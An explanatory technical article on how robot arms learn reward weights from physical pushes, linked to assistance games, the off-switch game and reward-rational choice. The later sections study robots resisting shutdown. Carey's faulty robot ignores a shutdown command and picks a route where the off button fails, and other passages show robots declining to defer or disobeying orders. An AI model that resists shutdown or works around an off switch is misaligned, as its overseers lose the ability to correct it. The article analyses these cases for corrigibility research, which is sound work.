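# Physical corrections of robots as evidence about reward: links to assistance games and reward-rational choice

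## How does a push on a robot arm become evidence about what the person wants?

Learning from physical corrections is a branch of robotics in which a robot revises its objective, as well as its position, when a person pushes, pulls or twists it during a task. It draws on older methods from control engineering, for making an arm yield safely to human contact, and from machine learning, for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Rice University, combined the two in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, with a rule simple enough to run while the arm is moving. The rule belongs to a wider line of research, much of it from Berkeley, that treats human actions as information about an objective the robot cannot observe.

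In their example, a robot moves a person's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table and carries it too high. The person knows the mug would break if it slipped from that height, so they push the arm down. What should the arm do after the person lets go?

With the usual controller, it goes back up. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for arms that people touch, the robot follows a desired path as though a spring and a damper tied it to that path. For a robot that moves along a single line, Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write the force as

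force = k(x_d − x) + b(v_d − v)

where x_d and v_d are the position and velocity that the plan calls for at that moment, x and v are the actual ones, and k and b set the stiffness and the damping. A push changes x. It leaves x_d alone, so the spring pulls the arm back to the old path when the push ends, and a person who wants the mug low has to keep pushing until it reaches the table. That is a sensible way to handle an accidental bump, and impedance control handles every push as one.

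Bajcsy and colleagues start from the fact that people often push a robot on purpose. The robot chose its planned path because that path scored best under its scoring rule. If someone deliberately changes the path, the rule is probably wrong, and the direction of the push gives information about how it is wrong.

### Rewards, features and imperfect choosers

The scoring rule is a reward function, which in this work is a weighted sum of features. Features are measurable aspects of the robot's path that a person may care about, such as the cup's tilt or its height above the table. The weights, written θ, set how much each feature counts. They differ between people, and a person's weights may change from task to task or day to day.

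Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed the behaviour was already optimal and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that persists in the field. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Real behaviour is also rarely optimal under any simple reward. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) addressed both problems by fitting a probability distribution over whole paths, which they tested on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. In their model, two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with more reward is exponentially more likely.

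The general form of this assumption is

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the option)

and a person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. The rationality coefficient β measures how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. At β = 1 an option worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and at β = 5 about 148 times. The formulas for pushes below have no separate β, which amounts to setting it to 1 and letting the size of the weights do its work.

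### The push as an observation

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the fullest derivation, which joins the 2017 paper to a sequel from 2018. Let x be the arm's state (its joint positions and velocities), u_r the torque that the robot applies at its joints, and u_h the torque that the person adds. The reward at each moment is

r = θ·φ(x, u_r, u_h) − λ‖u_h‖²

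Here φ is the list of feature values, each scaled between 0 and 1, and λ is a positive constant. The second term penalizes human effort, so a robot that keeps the mug low only because someone is holding it down scores worse than one that keeps it low on its own.

If the robot knew θ, it would face an ordinary planning problem. Because it doesn't, Losey and colleagues treat θ as a hidden part of the state of the world. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting over time in which the agent cannot see part of the state. The agent keeps a probability distribution over that part, called its belief, and updates it with each observation. The observations here are the pushes, which are unusual because they also move the arm and, through the effort term, lower the reward. A footnote in the paper describes the problem as a case of a more general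 one, the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows.

To learn anything from a push, the robot needs to know how likely that push would be under each possible θ. A uniform distribution would make every push equally likely whatever the person wanted, and the robot would learn nothing; this is the disturbance view in the language of probability. Losey and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational person instead:

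P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) = exp Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ) / ∫ exp Q(x, u_r + ũ; θ) dũ

The Q-value of an action is the total reward that follows if the agent takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. The integral over all the pushes ũ that the person might have given makes the probabilities sum to one. A firm downward push has a high Q-value if θ rewards closeness to the table and a low one otherwise, so a robot that feels such a push should shift its belief towards values of θ that reward closeness. Because the Q-value assumes optimal actions after the push, the model also assumes that the person pushes as if the robot will have learned the true θ by the next moment.

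In principle, the robot needs only Bayes' rule to update its belief and a POMDP solver to choose its actions. But the state includes two dimensions per joint plus one hidden weight per feature, so with seven joints and three features it has seventeen dimensions, all continuous. The robot has to respond within milliseconds or at most seconds, and no solver available to Losey and colleagues could handle a problem that size nearly that fast.

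### Five approximations

Losey and colleagues first assume that θ will become fully visible at the next time step. This turns the POMDP into a QMDP, which separates choosing the best action under the current belief from updating that belief after each push. A robot that plans this way never acts just to gather information. It also never relies on future pushes, which they consider desirable because the robot should not depend on the person to do its work.

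Next they drop the belief and keep only the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, the single most probable value of θ. The robot then no longer tracks how uncertain that estimate is. If one push and twenty consistent pushes lead to the same estimate, the next push can shift it just as easily in either case. Later work restored the uncertainty, according to the survey of the field in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026).

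The third step replaces single actions with whole paths. Φ(ξ) is the sum of the feature values along a path ξ. The robot plans the path that maximises θ·Φ(ξ) under its current estimate of θ, then follows it with impedance control, which retains the spring and damper. Besides safety, Losey and colleagues keep these because a person needs to feel resistance to tell what the robot is currently trying to do and whether it needs another push. Their robot therefore replans from the start of the task to the goal, since replanning from the position to which the person has dragged the arm would remove all resistance.

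Applying the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions slightly changes the model of the person as well as the arithmetic, so the same reward can predict different behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B on a small road map. Someone who chooses among whole paths takes each route a third of the time, whereas someone who chooses one action at a time by Q-value takes one route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

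A push, however, is a force at one instant and has no path of its own to score. The fourth approximation supplies one. Losey and O'Malley had already devised a way for a push to bend the upcoming stretch of the robot's desired path smoothly, and the learning rule borrows it to construct an intended trajectory, the whole path that the robot takes the person to have wanted:

ξ_intended = ξ_planned + μA⁻¹U

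U holds the person's force at the current moment and zeros at every other moment, μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend by tying each point on the path to its neighbours. Without that tie, the formula would move only the point where the person pushed. The designer has to choose A. The 2017 experiments used a version based on acceleration, and the 2021 paper specifies one based on velocity. The same push can produce a different intended path under each, so the path the robot treats as an observation depends partly on the designer's assumption about how people extend a local push to the rest of the task.

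The robot then treats the intended path as a Boltzmann-rational choice, with a penalty for straying from the plan that stands in for effort:

P(ξ_intended | ξ_planned; θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_intended) − λ‖ξ_intended − ξ_planned‖²)

To turn this into a proper probability the robot would have to integrate over every path the person could have wanted. The last approximation, Laplace's method, replaces that integral with one over a Gaussian bump centred on the planned path, which has a closed form. What remains is

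P ≈ exp(θ·[Φ(ξ_intended) − Φ(ξ_planned)] − λ‖ξ_intended − ξ_planned‖²)

The planned path is the best path only for the robot's current estimate of θ. For weights far from that estimate, the approximation is centered on the wrong path, so it works better for small revisions than for large ones.

### The update rule

One ingredient is missing. The approximate likelihood grows without limit as θ grows in the direction of the feature change, and taken alone it would send the weights to infinity. Losey and colleagues add a Gaussian prior centred on the robot's initial weights, with variance α. Maximising the product of prior and likelihood means setting one gradient to zero. The effort penalty drops out because it does not contain θ, and the answer is

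θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_intended) − Φ(ξ_planned))

The update raises a feature's weight if the intended path has more of that feature than the planned path, and lowers it if the intended path has less. The constant α, which set the width of the prior, acts as the learning rate in this update.

Others had already reached nearly the same formula by other methods. It matches a rule from coactive learning, in which a user improves on a machine's proposal, if the intended path is the planned path with one point moved. It also matches an online form of maximum margin planning, an earlier inverse reinforcement learning method, if the intended path is treated as a new demonstration. The contribution of Bajcsy and colleagues was to derive the formula as an approximate answer to how a robot should respond to being pushed, and to apply it during the task instead of before the next attempt.

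As an invented example, suppose the robot has two features, closeness to the table and uprightness of the cup, with starting weights (0, 0.5). These weights reward keeping the cup upright and ignore height. The person pushes the arm down, and the total feature values of the new path differ from those of the planned one by (0.4, −0.1) because the arm is much closer to the table and the cup is slightly more tilted. With α = 1, the new weights are (0 + 0.4, 0.5 − 0.1) = (0.4, 0.4). The person's path scored 0.05 lower than the robot's under the old weights but scores 0.12 higher under the new ones, so the robot replans and stays low for the rest of the task.

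The second weight fell too, although the person may never have meant to tilt the cup. To address this, the 2018 version of the rule updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. But even a careful push can be ambiguous. Ngui and colleagues point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's distance from the table edge, its posture and the length of its path, so a robot can fit the correction perfectly and still learn the wrong preference.

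If nobody pushes, U is zero, the intended path equals the planned path, and the weights don't change, so the robot learns nothing. Yet a person who watches the mug travel all the way to the table without intervening has presumably shown some approval. The Boltzmann model can represent that approval, because not pushing is one of the options in the integral and is likelier under some θ than others. The fifth approximation loses this information, because the simplified likelihood equals 1 for every θ when the intended path is the planned path.

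Recent work has begun to use the timing of corrections as evidence. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a seven-joint arm as it placed blocks in holes. Adding the moment of intervention to the position and direction of the person's first grasp improved estimates of the intended goal, provided the very late corrections were left out. Timing added nothing once the model included where the person let go, because people usually let go close to the goal. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) took 876 of those corrections and assumed that the person sees the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse as the intervention approaches. Values learned from that assumption gave the lowest average error in forecasting when a person would step in. Both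 methods can use the period without corrections before a push only after the push happens, and neither has yet controlled a robot during a task.

### Early tests

Losey and colleagues first tested how much their approximations hurt performance. They simulated a point robot carrying a cup across a plane, with one unknown weight, and compared their rule with a fuller QMDP solution that kept a proper belief over θ. When the simulated person followed the Boltzmann model, normalised regret (the reward lost by acting on the inferred objective instead of the true one) was 0.62 for the rule and 0.55 for the QMDP. They call this gap negligible compared with the loss under plain impedance control. The result is reassuring only within narrow bounds, because they allowed θ just two values, 0 and 1, to make the QMDP computable. The QMDP also assumes that θ becomes visible at the next step, so the comparison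 cannot measure the loss from that assumption.

A second simulation tested whether the robot needs to learn weights or could adopt the bent path as its new plan. The simulated person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. When the robot only bent its path, each push fixed a short stretch and the person had to keep pushing. The robot that learned weights followed the preferred path by itself after four corrections.

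The first user study tested the rule on a real seven-joint arm. Ten people each worked with a learning robot and an impedance-controlled one, and the experimenters varied the order. In one task the robot let the cup tilt, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Participants tried each task twice with each robot. The experimenters told them to get the right motion with as little interaction as possible.

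| Measure | Impedance control | Learning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction force | higher | lower | F(1,116) = 86.29 |
| Interaction time | higher | lower | F(1,116) = 75.52 |
| Task cost | higher | lower | F(1,116) = 21.85 |
| "Understanding" rating, out of 7 | 1.70 | 5.10 | F(1,9) = 118.56 |
| Easy to anticipate, out of 7 | 4.90 | 4.70 | no significant difference |

The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and chance alone would produce values as large as the first four less than once in ten thousand times. The 116 reflects the number of trials, but only ten people took part, each making two attempts at three tasks with each of two robots. Participants rated the learning robot as less effort to work with and more collaborative, but not more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode", which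 is a fair description because the robot had just replanned its whole path without any signal to the person.

Some of this contrast was inevitable, because the survey asked people whether the robot had learned, and an impedance-controlled robot cannot learn. The drop in force and time is better evidence. It shows that real pushes from untrained people, interpreted using all five approximations, move the weights in a useful direction quickly enough to make a difference within a fifteen-second motion.

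The study did not test whether the rule recovers what a person privately wants. The experimenters chose the true objective themselves and showed participants the desired path beforehand, because they had no other way to measure success. The robot had both relevant features in advance, one of which was always path length, and only one weight was unknown, so there was little room to misinterpret a push. All ten participants came from the Berkeley community and had technical backgrounds. Bajcsy and colleagues add that preferences about the timing of a motion would need a different way of inferring the intended path, and they leave open when a robot should apply a learned objective to a new task.

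## Is a physical correction a move in an assistance game, and does it make a robot accept being switched off?

The learning rule for pushes treats each push as evidence and assumes that the person's habits are fixed. But a person can also choose a push for what it will teach the robot, and a robot can act in ways that prompt a push. An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), allows for both by treating the person and the robot as players in the same game. Physical corrections fit the definition of a move in such a game. It is less clear that they give a robot any reason to let people switch it off, and they probably don't give one to an arm that uses this learning rule.

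### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game by a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, a rule for how the state changes, a set of possible values for the reward parameter θ, a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a prior over θ and the starting state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At the start, θ and the first state are drawn from the prior, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward.

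With plain inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. In CIRL, the two share her reward, so the robot is rewarded when she gets coffee. The definition doesn't reward teaching or learning directly, but both can increase the shared reward.

Planning for two agents with different private information is usually very hard, because each has to reason about everything the other has seen. Here the only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that tells her what to do for each possible θ. The coordinator's problem is a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). Because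 the coordinator knows the human's rule, it can infer from her action which values of θ are more likely. The current state and the robot's belief about θ capture everything in the history that matters for the future, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on them.

This makes the problem exponentially easier than the general two-agent case, though still hard. It also assumes that the two players can agree on their rules before the human sees θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible with real people.

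### Why an optimal human teaches

In their main example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform belief over θ from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes an "expert" who maximizes the reward from her own turn. Such an expert makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

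The expert's policy is not her best reply even to a robot that expects an expert. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so the expert makes two staples. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's. Starting with staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth 92(1 − θ), and starting with one of each leads to 51 pairs, worth 51. These totals are equal at θ = 41/92. By symmetry, an optimal human makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554.

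Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The instructive one also passed through other good areas, and the robot lost less reward afterwards, with both three and ten reward features. The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate rationality coefficient, β. At high β, many values of the reward parameters θ predict the same path, so the robot can't tell from the path which value is the demonstrator's. The experiment supports the claim that teaching helps the robot, but it involved no real people and so leaves open whether they teach this way.

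In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan examine whether robots should assume that people are teaching them. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a concern in the literature that a robot interpreting actions as lessons may perform worse when the person was not trying to teach.

### What the arm keeps of the game

In the assistance game, the arm's state is the world state, the person's push and the robot's motor torques are the two players' actions, and the feature weights are θ. Losey and colleagues call CIRL the most general formulation of their problem, but their approximations remove most of what makes it a game.

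Losey and colleagues first drop the person's reason to teach from the full game. Their model assumes that she expects the robot to know θ by the next moment, so she has no reason to push just to teach it. In the full game, someone who understood the update rule might push the mug lower than she wants it, because a deeper push changes the learned weight more. An arm using their model would mistake the exaggerated height for the one she wants. The omission is partly deliberate, because they want algorithms that suit imperfect everyday teachers.

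The arm plans on the same assumption, so it also has no reason to ask for a correction. An optimal player might slow down where two plausible paths diverge so that the person has time to push, but the arm never does.

Finally, the MAP estimate discards the robot's uncertainty. A robot that will receive no more evidence can ignore this uncertainty, because the reward is linear in θ and a path's expected reward is therefore its reward under the mean θ. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in CIRL, once the human has finished teaching, the robot's best policy is the one that is optimal for its mean estimate. But the uncertainty matters when the robot is deciding whether to let someone stop it, because that person's decision would be evidence about θ.

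### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced that situation to a single proposal. The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. She knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can

- act at once and bypass her, which yields U;
- propose the action and wait, after which she either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0);
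- switch itself off, which yields 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to defer is what waiting yields beyond the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By Theorem 1, Δ is then never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to both signs. This is because free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off on average. The result depends on the human's choice tracking U. If the robot modelled the switch as going off at random, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0 and could never beat the better of the two.

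By Corollary 1, if a robot is certain of U, waiting for the human's decision is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. Her decision gives the robot no new information about U, and if she is not perfectly rational, it might be a mistake.

Theorem 2 covers the cases between, for a noisy human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)) and a robot whose belief is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write β for the inverse of the rationality coefficient.) The result is

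Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrides what the robot would have done by itself. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how sharply her decisions respond to U. The second is the loss the robot would expect if her interventions were random. The robot defers when the first exceeds the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think it always should: a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool ought not to offer the toddler an off switch.

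Suppose, for example, that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1. Deferring to a rational human is worth 7, because she stops the action when it is bad, so Δ = 7 − 1 = 6. If she blocks good actions and allows bad ones, each at rate ε, deferring is worth 7(1 − ε) − 6ε = 7 − 13ε.

| Robot's belief about the action | Acting | Deferring | Deferring is better while |
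|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (probability 0.7) or −20 (0.3) | 1 | 7 − 13ε | ε < 6/13, about 0.46 |
| +10 (probability 0.95) or −20 (0.05) | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5ε | ε < 0.095 |
| Worth 1 for certain | 1 | 1 − ε | never |

The robots in the first and last rows have the same best estimate but behave in opposite ways. The first robot would defer to a person whose decisions are barely better than chance. The second row shows how quickly this tolerance for human error shrinks as the robot grows more confident.

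Theorem 2 assumes a Gaussian belief and a logistic error curve, so it does not apply to this example, which has neither. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered those assumptions unnatural and dropped them in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They proved that, for any belief and any pattern of error, whether the robot should defer depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. It is useful to separate the two kinds of error because someone who approves everything is always right about good actions and always wrong about bad ones. Deferring to her in the first row is worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as ignoring her.

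Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making a robot less sure than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait for the human's decision but made it less useful. Its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, a robot might disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

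### A robot with only a best guess

Losey and colleagues do not discuss what these equations imply for the arm, so what follows is an inference. A robot that keeps only a MAP estimate is in the last row of the table. If it had to choose between acting and waiting for permission, and allowed for any chance of human error, it would take every action its estimate favoured. The real arm never faces this choice. Its impedance controller makes it yield to a hand whatever the weights are.

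A simulation in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) supports the inference. The robot first learned the human's utility from 30 noisy preferences, then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer to the human. Over 1,000 runs, a robot with only a MAP estimate of that utility never deferred. Robots that kept some measure of uncertainty did defer, with little difference between the three methods of computing it. When Benavoli and colleagues added a penalty for communicating, a robot that was certain of the human's utility would not defer even to a perfectly rational human. Physical corrections also carry a penalty, because pushing a robot's arm takes effort.

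Having the arm's rule keep a distribution over θ would help only partly. With the rule's simplified likelihood and Gaussian prior, the full posterior is a Gaussian whose variance stays at α no matter how many times a person pushes the arm. The robot would have some reason to defer, but the pushes would not reduce its uncertainty about θ.

The arm can still obey in another sense, by changing its estimate after a push and replanning. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots of this kind, which update their estimate of θ after each order and then take the best action under that estimate. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior, follows the first order if any robot of this kind would. A MAP robot may refuse it, because a strong enough prior can outweigh one order. For the arm, a small α means a strong prior, so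 a single push may barely change the path.

### Objections to deference through uncertainty

Milli and colleagues also question whether robots should always obey. In their model, a robot must sometimes disobey to do better than one that follows every order, and the optimal robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns θ, it comes to follow her orders only when they are best, so deference that comes from uncertainty is temporary. That is welcome if the robot has learned the right θ, but they are wary of assuming it has. A robot whose model lacks a feature the human cares about obeys too little, whereas one whose model has irrelevant extra features obeys more, so they recommend giving robots richer models and erring towards obedience.

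Carey (2017) gives an example of a faulty robot in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In the example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot computes the value as 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so no evidence about θ can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of games, and the outcome of each of these is worth −50. They contribute −2.5 to the average, which is therefore negative, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

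Hard-coding the shutdown command brings the average back up to 0.9, unless the robot can find a route on which the button does not work, in which case the faulty robot takes that route. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. With a reward that exactly offsets what it loses by shutting down, it would still avoid the button for the slightest gain.

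None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot's belief is a correct posterior. But people want an off switch mainly for robots whose beliefs are wrong, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those robots. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a system could fit within CIRL.

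The impedance controller is a modest example of such a module. The arm's planner also has no incentive to work around the controller, because it never anticipates a push and so cannot favour paths on which pushes are less likely. Wängberg and colleagues list this sort of ignorance as one of four approaches to safe shutdown, along with indifference, a preference for shutdown, and uncertainty. A fuller solution to the assistance game would anticipate pushes, so it would need well-founded uncertainty to replace the protection that ignorance provides.

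*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a robot that defers without relying on uncertainty. The robot has separate utilities for deference, keeping the switch working, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, weighted so that deference always takes priority. It waits for the human whenever it can, however sure it is and however often the human errs. This also avoids a problem Garber and colleagues found, in which giving the human more information can make the robot less inclined to wait when each player sees only part of the situation. The drawback is that the robot would let even a toddler switch it off. Nayebi's proof that the human does not lose on average requires her to press the switch whenever shutdown has the higher expected value, and requires shutdown itself to be harmless on average.

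### Solving larger games

Until recently, researchers could only solve assistance games with about twenty possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where to put a block were wrong. The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next action, and a tree search uses both predictions to choose a move. With a simulated builder, the algorithm placed about 27 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0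 for a human expert.

The assistant also learns from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant removed the other extra blocks. This is much like the mug example, except that the assistant keeps a distribution over goals. However, the assistant solves only the robot's half of the game, by finding the best response to a fixed model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues fitted that model to 18 recorded sessions with five people, after finding that models of a reward-maximising player predicted real players poorly.

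Two papers from July 2026 address both parts of this question, under restrictions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac begin with a case in which a person cannot correct a robot that learns in the usual way. Two stacked blocks are in place and two remain, one for each player, and the person moves first. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, so the person has one good first move if she wants A and two if she wants B. A robot that expects her to build as if alone therefore treats a block at the side as twice as likely under A. If its prior for A was b, its new belief in A is at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, this is below one half, and the robot completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, she also gets B. She therefore cannot get A, even though the robot has the right list of goals and a full belief over them.

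A robot that expects teaching reads the same move differently. It reasons that someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, since that rules out A, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning solves the whole game exactly if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The paperclip game doesn't meet these conditions, because the person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to send her signal. Pushes on an arm don't meet them either, because they always take effort. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer the doubt about assuming teaching by arguing that such a robot responds more to what people do, whether or not they mean to teach. Their evidence for this is the block example, which had no human participants.

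*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats many times with a preference that may change each round. It gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee. Over time, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In its model, the assistant sees the reward after every round, unlike a robot arm, and the human must follow her own learning algorithm.

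## How does reward-rational choice put pushes, switch-offs and demonstrations in one formula?

The off-switch game and the learning rule for pushes each use their own model of how likely a human act would be under each possible θ. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single model for both, which also covers demonstrations, spoken instructions and several other kinds of feedback. They treat each act as a choice from a set of options, which may be implicit, and assume that people tend to choose options that lead to better robot behaviour.

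### Options and the paths they stand for

A designer who uses the framework must supply the choice set C, which contains the options the robot assumes the person had, and the grounding ψ, which translates each option into a robot path. The robot needs this translation because its reward function can score only paths, not button presses or sentences. If someone compares two paths on a screen, the choice set is those two paths and the grounding leaves them unchanged. The choice set and grounding take more thought to specify for most other acts.

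The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several paths, as the instruction "avoid the rug" could, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)). The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r, C) × P(r) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A reward function gains probability when the choice is likelier under it than under its rivals, and that depends on the options the person passed over as well as the one she took. As β grows, the update hardens into a constraint: the robot discards any reward function under which another option would have scored higher.

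### Where the exponential comes from

Many rules would predict that people usually choose well but sometimes don't. Jeon and colleagues justify this one by starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. They describe such a person as someone whose choices are worth, on average, ε less than the best option. Many probability distributions fit that description. They choose the one with the most entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, because any other would add assumptions about the person.

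Finding it means maximising −Σ P(c) log P(c) under two conditions: the probabilities sum to one, and the average reward equals the best reward minus ε. Setting the derivative for each option to zero gives

log P(c) = β·r(ψ(c)) + constant

which is the Boltzmann rule. Here β is the multiplier attached to the condition on average reward, and each ε fixes one β. As the shortfall approaches zero, β goes to infinity. A shortfall as large as random choice would produce gives β = 0, and a larger one makes β negative, which describes someone who tends to pick bad options.

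The value of β also depends on what is at stake. Suppose a person chooses between options worth 1 and 0, and loses 0.12 on average by not always picking the better one. She then picks the better one 88 per cent of the time, so β is about 2. If the options are worth 10 and 0, the same average loss means she picks the better one 98.8 per cent of the time, and β is about 0.44. So a β that fits someone's pushes may not fit her use of an off switch.

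A designer can use the derivation to decide what to assume when only a person's average shortfall is known, but it is not evidence that people behave this way. Jeon and colleagues call the result equivalent to settling for good enough, but it matches Simon's idea only loosely. Someone with a threshold never accepts an option below it, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person occasionally makes a terrible choice, because the condition restricts only her average shortfall.

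### Four kinds of feedback

Four of the acts that Jeon and colleagues cover bear directly on a robot arm.

| Act | Choice set | Path that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the robot could take | The path itself |
| Correction | Every displacement Δq of the arm at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly through the displaced point |
| Improvement | The improved path and the planned path | The path itself |
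| Off | Switch off, or do nothing | Off: the planned path so far, then no movement. Nothing: the planned path |

The choice set limits what the robot can learn. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which a rug lies between a robot and its goal. A demonstration that goes around the rug is evidence that the person dislikes the rug being crossed and that she values the goal, since some of the alternative demonstrations never reach it. A correction is evidence only about the rug, because it bends the path without moving its ends, so every option reaches the goal.

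The same push can support different conclusions depending on whether the robot treats it as an improvement or a correction. In an invented example, a person can leave the robot's arm where it is or push it down by 10, 20 or 30 cm, and she pushes it down by 10. One hypothesis is that she wants the mug as low as possible, which makes the four options worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. Another is that she wants it exactly 10 cm lower, which makes them worth −1, 0, −1 and −2. If the robot treats the push as an improvement, it compares 10 cm only with no push. With β = 1, the probability of her choice is 0.73 under both hypotheses, so the push doesn't favour either. If the robot treats the push as a correction, it also compares 10 cm with the larger pushes, and the probabilities become 0.09 and 0.53. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants the mug exactly 10 cm lower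 rises to 86 per cent.

The correction row cites the 2017 learning rule as its source but differs from it by normalising over all the displacements the person could have made. The 2017 derivation begins with a similar integral over paths, but its last approximation leaves only the difference between the pushed path and the planned one. In the example, that difference is 1 under both hypotheses, so the simplified rule cannot distinguish between them either. In practice, the simplified rule is closer to the improvement row.

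The correction row also omits the effort penalty that Losey and colleagues include. Without it, the robot assumes that a deeper push would have taken no extra effort, so it reads a modest push as a modest preference. If pushes of 10, 20 and 30 cm carry effort penalties of 0.5, 2 and 4.5, the probability that the person wants the mug exactly 10 cm lower falls from 86 to 58 per cent, because someone who wants it as low as possible might also stop early. Jeon and colleagues note that their model could include effort.

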